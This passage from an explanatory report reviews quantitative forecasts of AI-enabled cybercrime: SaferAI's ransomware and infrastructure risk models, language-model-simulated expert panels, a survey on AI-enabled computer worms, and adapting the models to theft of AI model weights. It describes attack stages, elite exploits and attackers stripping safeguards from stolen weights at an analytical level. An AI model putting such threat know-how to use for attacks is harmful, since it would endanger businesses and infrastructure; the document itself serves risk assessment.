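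Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present the nine models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, which has six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the loss from a successful attack.
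3. Estimate these factors for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI's abilities, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

RAND's experts scored attackers as they were in 2024. The estimates in SaferAI's models depend on how capable the attackers' AI is, so they can change as AI improves.

### Nine scenarios

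Murray and colleagues combined RAND's classes of attacker with types of target and methods of attack. They kept combinations that were realistic, had often happened before and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

| Class | Attack | Expected loss with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Trick a business into paying a false invoice | Higher (largest increase) |
| OC2 | Buy stolen passwords, copy private data and demand money | Higher |
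| OC2 | Steal passwords and sell them to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Overload the systems of a bank or retailer | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized business | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Cut off power at a regional electricity company | Higher |
| OC4 | Cut off power at a large electricity company | Higher |
| OC5 | Steal designs from an aerospace contractor | Lower |

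The study took the stages of each attack from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and included a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack.

### One scenario in numbers

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Many criminals, known as affiliates, rent it from a service for about a fifth of each ransom. In the small-business scenario, the affiliate is a group of about ten people that attacks businesses with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a software flaw, copies the victim's data and then encrypts it.

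To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates. They assumed that 200 were groups of ten and that 40% of these groups attacked businesses of this size. Of the resulting 80 groups, they assumed that 40% both copied and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Their plausible range was 1 to 40.

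Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts a group makes each year in three ways. A group of ten has enough labour for about 150. Affiliates' known successes suggest 350, if 10% of attacks succeed. At the same success rate, a group that needs one paid ransom a month has to make 400 attempts, if 30% of victims pay. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, but their estimates for the stages of the attack imply a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, the 350 becomes about 550, the 400 becomes 625, and a group that makes 200 attempts collects fewer than four ransoms a year.

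The 6.4% is the product of nine chances:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4%

In order, these are the chances of getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, mapping the network, spreading to other machines, collecting data, keeping contact with the malware, moving the data out and encrypting the files. Each is the chance of success if the previous stage succeeded.

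A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. Payments average $550,000, but only 30% of victims pay, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly loss without AI is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom payments to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The check doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up 80% of the loss. It also can't show whether the individual factors are right, because half as many attempts with twice the chance of success would give the same total.

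### From benchmark scores to better odds

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. They ranked these by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had earned rewards for finding. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had language models rank its tasks and a human expert check some of the ranking.

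The study tied each factor to one benchmark, and some of the pairings are weak. For example, it tied the chance that a victim pays to Cybench because some of that benchmark's puzzles involve cryptography. A company's backups and insurance probably matter more to whether it pays.

The method also assumes that an AI able to do one task can do every easier one, which isn't true. The best agent on BountyBench for which they had results found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. Murray and colleagues added the ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks from 1 with a sum no greater than that:

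1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

They therefore treated the agent as able to find flaws 1 to 14, although it had missed twelve of them and found three much harder ones.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part in the Delphi study. In a typical question, they estimated the chance that the attackers would gain administrator rights if their AI could do every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. Each round had 50 such questions, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for this one scenario.

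Some experts thought AI would bring in new criminal groups. Others replied that the main barrier to becoming a ransomware affiliate isn't technical, since the service has to accept the group first. LockBit, once the most active service, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of a human panel, prompting it to answer as five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

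### Combining the estimates

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values to estimate the uncertainty in the result. Each time, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Because each calculation uses only one expert's answers, an expert who expects AI to help attackers on every factor produces some very high losses. These would be rarer if the program mixed experts' answers.

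The simulated experts also estimated the small-business scenario. Their likeliest values were:

| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that can do the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
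| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| The other four stages combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Loss per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product of the factors, per year | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

The combined chance of success for the four stages stays at 59% because Murray and colleagues didn't ask about AI's effect on any stage with at least an 85% chance of success. With late-2025 AI, the higher overall chance of success explains over half of the increase in loss on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up.

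In the simulation, the likeliest yearly loss with late-2025 AI is $103 million, and 90% of the results lie between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With AI that can do the hardest tasks, the likeliest loss is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million is close to the $102 million for attackers without AI, but this doesn't mean that AI makes no difference, because the likeliest value can be far below the average when a distribution has a long tail of high values. Murray and colleagues compare averages, and on that basis AI raises the loss.

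### Results across the scenarios

Late-2025 AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues had left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine aren't a fair sample of cyberattacks.

The two decreases, for aerospace espionage and ransomware against large companies, are partly a product of the method. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the human-reviewed estimates without AI, and that alone can lower an average. For quantities such as the number of groups, the simulation uses a distribution with the average

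(lowest + 4 × likeliest + highest) ÷ 6

If the lowest value is 1, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 100, the average is 23.5. If an expert thinks AI changes nothing, yet answers 5, 10 and 15, the average falls to 10.

No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. According to the simulated experts, more attempts would attract police attention and require more infrastructure. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

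### Whether language models can replace the experts

In the small-business scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human panel's estimated increase in total loss was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. If the humans were right, the other eight scenarios probably understate the risk. However, a few very high human estimates pulled up the average.

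In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more systematically. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study, so the test is not fully independent. In each panel, either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 played five experts. The same model also ran the Delphi rounds, summarising the answers for the panel.

Nobody can observe the true effect of AI on the number of ransomware groups, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on something they could check. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line. On BountyBench, the panels had a modest advantage over guessing the average for each type of task, which gave a correlation of 0.79. On Cybench, the correlation was near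 zero or negative when the panels saw only anonymous numbers and rose above 0.85 when they had descriptions of the agents and the benchmark.

Correlation can miss large errors, since a panel that doubled every true score would still have a perfect correlation of 1. The panels' average error on Cybench is more reassuring, at less than five percentage points. Even so, predicting benchmark scores is a different task from predicting what criminals will do. Lorenz and Fritz describe the test as one that a reliable panel must pass, though a panel that passes may still be wrong about things nobody can check.

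They then gave the ransomware questions to their own panels. For AI that can do the hardest tasks, the median answers after two rounds were:

| | No AI | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| Total attempts (product) | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

The simulated panels gave similar reasons, such as law enforcement and the limited capacity of ransomware services, but one expected about 19 times as many attempts as the other. These estimates therefore depend heavily on the choice of language model, and readers can infer little about the size of an estimate from a sensible-sounding explanation.

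Rereading the models' reasoning also exposed a badly worded question. It asked for the average ransom, and the briefing gave both the average payment, $550,000, and the share of victims who pay, 30%. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, which is 30% of that. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. Delphi rounds can spread mistakes as well as correct them. Before the rewording, one Opus expert read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its answer to $275,000 after learning that the figure was an outlier.

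### One overall judgment or many small ones

One critic of SaferAI's approach thinks experts would be more accurate if researchers described the AI to them in detail and asked them to estimate the total yearly damage directly. The experts could then consider anything that seems important, including effects the risk model's designers left out.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and cite older studies in which splitting up a question improved estimates. Experts asked about total damage may also have different attacks in mind. Unlike a single total, separate estimates show which part of an attack AI helps most. But the researchers concede they don't know whether the gain from narrow questions outweighs the errors from combining the answers.

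If experts overestimate each of nine probabilities by 10%, the product is about 2.4 times its true value (1.1^9). If their errors are also about 10% but independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the typical error in the product is only about 30%. Splitting a question into parts therefore works best when experts don't share a bias about AI.

The critic also objects that the method hides disagreement about how the designers combined the answers, since experts may agree on every small question and still disagree about the total. The researchers think some of the disagreement about the total would come from experts imagining different scenarios. They would like to ask about both the small questions and the total, and use the overall judgments to correct the detailed model, but haven't yet had the time or money.

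### When profits attract attackers

Another objection is that attacks could increase sharply once they become very profitable, and companies losing a lot of money would improve their defences. SaferAI's researchers agree that their models don't capture this well. They could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link. The researchers doubt that asking experts for a total instead would solve the problem.

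Suppose AI doubles the chance of success. If nothing else changes, losses double. If the higher profits also double the number of groups, losses quadruple. In general, if the number of groups grows as the chance of success p raised to a power e, losses grow as

p × p^e = p^(1+e)

With e = 2, doubling p multiplies losses by eight. If companies then halve p by installing fixes faster, losses return to their original level once the extra groups leave. But groups may leave more slowly than they arrived, because they have already paid for tools and training.

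The experts could allow for some of this when they estimated the number of groups at each level of AI. But they answered each question separately, and nobody asked them how defenders would respond.

### The rise in autumn 2026

The models link losses to AI's abilities, not to dates, so they include no prediction for autumn 2026. Attacks by people using AI rose sharply that autumn, which gives a rough test of the direction and size of the estimates.

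On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This supports Murray and colleagues' assumption that attackers can get the AI they need despite developers' safeguards. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. If AI mainly increased the number of attempts, one would expect attacks to become cheaper and more persistent, though the simulated experts thought this factor was the least likely to dominate.

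Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is 52 a day instead of fewer than seven, or about eight times as many. In the small-business scenario, the simulated experts' likeliest values imply that successful attacks rise 2.1 times with late-2025 AI and 4.6 times with AI that can do the hardest tasks. The human experts' medians imply six times as many attempts with the strongest AI, before counting any improvement in the chance of success.

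The Japanese increase is therefore closer to the human panel's estimates, but the comparison is rough. The reports cover many kinds of breach in one country over 16 days, and one compromised supplier could lead many customers to file reports. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the exact share is unknown.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning fits the higher losses in the two electricity scenarios, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or what they cost.

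The British agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant as AI improves, so if companies respond to the rise by tightening security, the models' estimates of later losses will be too high.

### Adapting the model to an AI developer

The aerospace scenario is the closest to a theft of model weights, because in it a state's best hackers break into a company to steal valuable files. A forecaster could keep most of its stages but estimate the chance of a theft instead of the loss in dollars, since that loss is hard to define for weights.

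Suppose five states each make two attempts a year to steal a developer's weights. Each attempt has an 80% chance of getting in, 80% of running malicious code, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 80% of finding the weights, 60% of reaching them and 10% of moving them out unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 2.2%

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 20%. If AI raises the chance of getting in from 80% to 90%, the yearly chance only rises to 22%. If AI instead raises the chance of moving the weights out from 10% to 20%, the yearly chance rises to 36%. Improving an already likely stage can't help an attacker much, so the forecast depends heavily on how AI affects the hardest stage.

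Murray and colleagues put the chance of moving data out in a ransomware attack at 85% and assumed AI wouldn't change it. Forecasting the theft of model weights needs a new estimate for this stage, because weights are far larger than a small company's files and developers can limit how much data leaves their networks. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures how well an AI can move terabytes out without setting off an alarm.

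Like the earlier calculation from RAND's scores, this one covers only a single route. If the network route has a 2.2% chance of success and a separate attempt through an insider has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one works is

0.022 + 0.03 − 0.022 × 0.03 ≈ 5.1%

The number of attempts is a guess here too, since neither RAND nor SaferAI estimates it for AI developers. A forecaster also can't reuse the aerospace scenario's estimates of AI's effect, since they came only from simulated experts and imply that late-2025 AI makes the best state hackers less successful. Developers could measure some of the other inputs. For example, a developer could hire testers to copy a dummy file as large as its weights, both with and without help from AI, and record how often they succeed before anyone notices.

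## A survey of experts on AI-enabled computer worms

SaferAI's models link losses to AI's abilities but don't forecast when AI will acquire those abilities. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey experts and superforecasters about both the link and the timing. The survey covered computer worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine on their own. Worms can hit any computer, so the survey isn't specifically about AI developers. It is useful here because AI's hacking abilities have improved quickly since then, providing an early test of how well experts foresee what attackers will be able to do.

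### The scarce ingredient

Halstead and Righetti studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is getting an "elite" exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). An elite exploit works on more than 10 million systems, needs no action by the victim, lets an attacker run any code remotely, and gives the attacker at least administrator rights. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. Halstead and Righetti estimate that developing one costs $100,000 to $1 million, far more than the $10,000 budget of a lone professional hacker (OC2).

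A 2017 leak served as a natural experiment. NSA analysts had reportedly spent almost a year developing an elite exploit called EternalBlue. On 14 April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published it with other stolen NSA tools. North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm on 12 May, and Russia used it in NotPetya on 27 June. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use has no other major worm after 2008.

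Elite exploits were scarce even for states. The two states may have been unable to write one themselves, or they may have had their own and kept them for spying, since using an exploit in a worm reveals it to everyone. The leaked exploits were free and would soon be useless anyway, because Microsoft had released a fix in March.

Anyone could download the leaked tools, but no lone hacker used them to make a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most users installed the fix. Even WannaCry contained serious mistakes, including an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours. So AI that could write exploits but not help with the rest of a worm might change less than the leak suggests. But Halstead and Righetti think AI that is good at one task would probably be good at the other, because both depend on general coding ability.

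Elite exploits would also help attackers steal model weights. RAND scored OC2 attackers only 2 out of 5 for finding and using a single zero-day, and that score would be out of date if AI could write exploits for them.

### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti multiply each attacker class's capability by its willingness, and the resulting chance of an attack by the damage. They split capability into writing the exploit and doing everything else. These are the median answers from the second wave of the survey, with the experts' answer first and the superforecasters' second:

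| Class | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Attack within a year (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| OC2 | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 7% | 85% / 99% | 0% / 0.03% |
| OC3 | 1% / 25% | 5% / 50% | 60% / 90% | 0.03% / 11% |
| OC4 | 27% / 70% | 55% / 95% | 57% / 18% | 8% / 12% |
| OC5 | 94% / 95% | 98% / 99% | 35% / 5% | 32% / 5% |

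Combining the classes gives a yearly chance of about 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti's own medians give 4%. These figures are simplified because they come from multiplying single estimates, while the paper simulates the full range of each estimate. For comparison, two worms since 2009 equal a rate of about 13% a year.

The respondents did not estimate the damage. Halstead and Righetti assumed a range of $1 billion to $150 billion. They based this on their estimates of the damage from WannaCry, about $1 billion, and NotPetya, about $10 billion, and thought worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion.

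The model probably understates what AI could do for lone hackers. It assumes that all members of a class are equally capable, so if 25% of OC2 hackers could write elite exploits, this would enter the model as a 25% chance that all of them could. But respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 of these hackers. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, and if 7% of those could do everything else a worm requires, 175 people could launch one, so the chance that at least one OC2 hacker could is close to 100%.

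### The survey and its results

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to imagine a study at the end of 2025 which found that the best AI let 25% of OC2 hackers develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that developers released such models with public weights and no safeguards. The baseline for comparison was a scenario in which AI stopped improving.

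Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025. The second wave, in December and January, again had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Respondents received about $700 on average and read a 16-page summary of the evidence, which left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates to avoid influencing them. They could not discuss and revise their answers, as they would have in a Delphi study.

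| Median forecast for 2026 | Baseline | If AI has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

So the chance of a very damaging worm roughly tripled, and expected damage rose between three and five times.

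Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures implausible, because damage from past worms implies about $1 billion a year. The experts' answers also don't fit together well. They gave a 12% chance of a $10 billion worm, which implies about $2.4 billion a year from the first such attack, far less than the $15 billion a year they estimated for all attacks.

Very small probabilities explain part of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. Taking $3 trillion as a typical value in that range, this adds

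0.00095 × $3 trillion ≈ $2.9 billion

to the expected damage. An expert who wrote 0.01% instead would add only $0.3 billion, and few people can say which of the two is right. The increase from the baseline is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because an expert who exaggerates both figures by the same factor still gets the right ratio.

### Where respondents disagreed

Almost all respondents thought some lone hackers would release a destructive worm if they could, but they disagreed far more about gangs and states. The median superforecaster gave a 90% chance that at least one gang (OC3) would be willing, while Halstead and Righetti put it at 4%. They argue that a worm attracts too much police attention. For this reason, the gang behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million machines, never used it for a major attack.

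For states like North Korea (OC4), the experts' median estimate was 57% and the superforecasters' was 18%. North Korea has already released one such worm, WannaCry, but it brought in only about $250,000, while a targeted theft from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025 brought in up to $1.5 billion. Experts also disagreed about whether OC4 attackers could write an elite exploit, with some putting the chance at 1–5% and others at more than 50%.

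The two groups' totals in the first table are fairly close, but the experts attribute most of the risk to the strongest states, while the superforecasters attribute most of it to gangs and weaker states. A government that wanted to reduce the risk would need to know which group was right, because it can arrest gang members but has to deter a state by other means.

Respondents also considered two ways to reduce the risk. One was to keep models proprietary and train them to refuse dangerous requests, and the other was to give defenders a four-month head start. The median respondent thought both would help, but many worried that skilled attackers would steal a model's weights, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service. The risk from worms therefore depends partly on how well AI developers protect their weights.

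### Dates that came too late

In the first wave, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters when AI would reach the capability in their scenario. The median answers were 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters according to their summary, but 2032 and 2030 according to a later chapter.

In early 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. Mythos also wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that needed no action by the victim and gave the attacker full control of the machine, though too few computers run FreeBSD for this to count as an elite exploit.

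Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met their condition, because no company has released a model like Mythos without strong safeguards. The tests also involved expert teams with a lot of computing power, whereas the condition is about moderately skilled hackers. But they can't rule out that a version without strong safeguards would meet it, and they call both forecast dates conservative.

Participants in an earlier survey made a clearer mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Most thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched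 such a team by April 2025. If a test already exists, running it is a better way to find out what AI can do now than asking experts.

Forecasts have also underestimated AI progress in other fields. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

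| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
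| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The four forecasts aren't independent tests, because one burst of progress can make them all too slow. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The record supports moving forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but it doesn't show that damage will follow as quickly.

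One of Todd's explanations also applies to hacking. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so early progress looks small. Two exploits in several hundred attempts looked like a near-total failure, but the next big improvement came within months. Anyone who assumed scores would keep rising by the same number of points would have expected it much later.

The worm survey differs from Todd's ranking in that its superforecasters gave an earlier date than its experts. The experts specialised in cybersecurity and its connection with AI, but knowing how hard it is for people to write exploits may not help much in predicting when AI will write them.

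### Why the forecast can outlast the date

The result that risk triples if AI gains the capability is a conditional forecast. It doesn't depend on when AI gains it. To get an overall forecast, a forecaster combines the two conditional estimates with c, the chance that the capability is available:

overall chance = c × chance with the capability + (1 − c) × chance without it

With the survey's medians, this gives:

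| Chance that the capability is available (c) | Overall chance, experts | Overall chance, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 26% | 10% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% |

In 2025, someone who believed the dates would have chosen a low c, but after seeing what Mythos could do, they could raise it without repeating the survey. In the biosecurity survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The experts were wrong by years about when AI would do so, but researchers could still use the 1.5% estimate once they knew that it had.

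The 41% estimate may still be wrong, because respondents who underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have misjudged how much it would help attackers. The scenario also assumed public weights and no safeguards, so the estimate doesn't apply to a model that only vetted defenders can use. Defenders can use AI too. Halstead and Righetti expect such models to raise the risk for the first few months, while users are still installing fixes. After that the effect is less clear, because software companies can use AI to find flaws before they release a product.

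A conditional forecast also doesn't show that the condition causes the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A forecaster could correctly predict a bad economy if the party wins, even if the party does no harm. Similarly, if AI helps a quarter of hackers write elite exploits, AI has improved quickly in general, and some of the added risk may come from its other abilities. Restricting exploit-writing alone might then reduce the risk by less than the survey suggests.

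Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Unlike with a real cyberattack, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see what that change caused.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If the capability doesn't become available in the year in question, nobody can score the forecast. Even if it does, a 41% chance of a $10 billion worm leaves a 59% chance of none, so a year without one would be only weak evidence that the experts were wrong.

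### What experts expected in mid-2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, provides a newer set of conditional forecasts. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, after the announcement of Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median forecasts of the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The last row projects losses forward at their 2022 to 2025 growth rate of about 27% a year, which took them from $10.3 billion to almost $21 billion.

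| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Growth per year from 2025 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion | 14% |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion | 22% |
| Past growth continues | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion | 27% |

Even with rapid AI progress, the experts expected losses to grow more slowly than in the previous three years. That may be reasonable, since few quantities keep doubling every three years. But given the record on AI's abilities, the forecast could also be too low. The experts did give a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progress is rapid.

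The figures for 2026 also illustrate Alexander's point. The rapid forecast for 2026 is $6 billion higher, even though AI's abilities in 2030 can't cause losses in 2026. The experts presumably reasoned that if AI is very advanced in 2030, it was probably already improving quickly in 2026.

These losses include fraud, and many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised deception to drive the increase. The forecasts are therefore more informative about criminals who trick people than about those who might steal a model or poison its data.

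The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, with a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031. Together these give

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

by 2031. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

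### Sample size, wording and selection

Four experts are too few to show what experts in general think. Suppose a survey draws them at random from a large population. Each has a 50% chance of being above the population's median, so the chance that all four are on the same side of it is

2 × 0.5^4 = 12.5%

Even the range from the lowest answer to the highest misses the true median one time in eight. With eight experts, the chance of a miss falls below 1%. But a wide range isn't very informative, and individual answers about willingness ran from nearly 0% to over 60%. With 100 experts, the true median would fall between the 40th and 61st lowest answers about 95% of the time.

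The sample may be unrepresentative, and adding more respondents would not by itself fix that. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were available and easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. People who already found its argument convincing may have been more willing to take part. All respondents also read the same summary, which presented elite exploits as the main obstacle, so their later agreement on this point is weaker evidence than if they had each come to that view independently.

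Wording can change the answers as much as the choice of respondents. The first wave's questions about capability and willingness covered three months, and the second wave's covered 12. A 10% chance in each three-month period is a 34% chance over a year if the periods are independent, so someone who gives similar answers to both questions is inconsistent. The 25% threshold also matters, because much of the added risk could arrive before AI met it. If AI enabled only 1% of OC2 hackers to write elite exploits, that would still be 100 to 1,000 people.

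As with model theft, a strict definition can make a forecast look wrong when it was nearly right. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.
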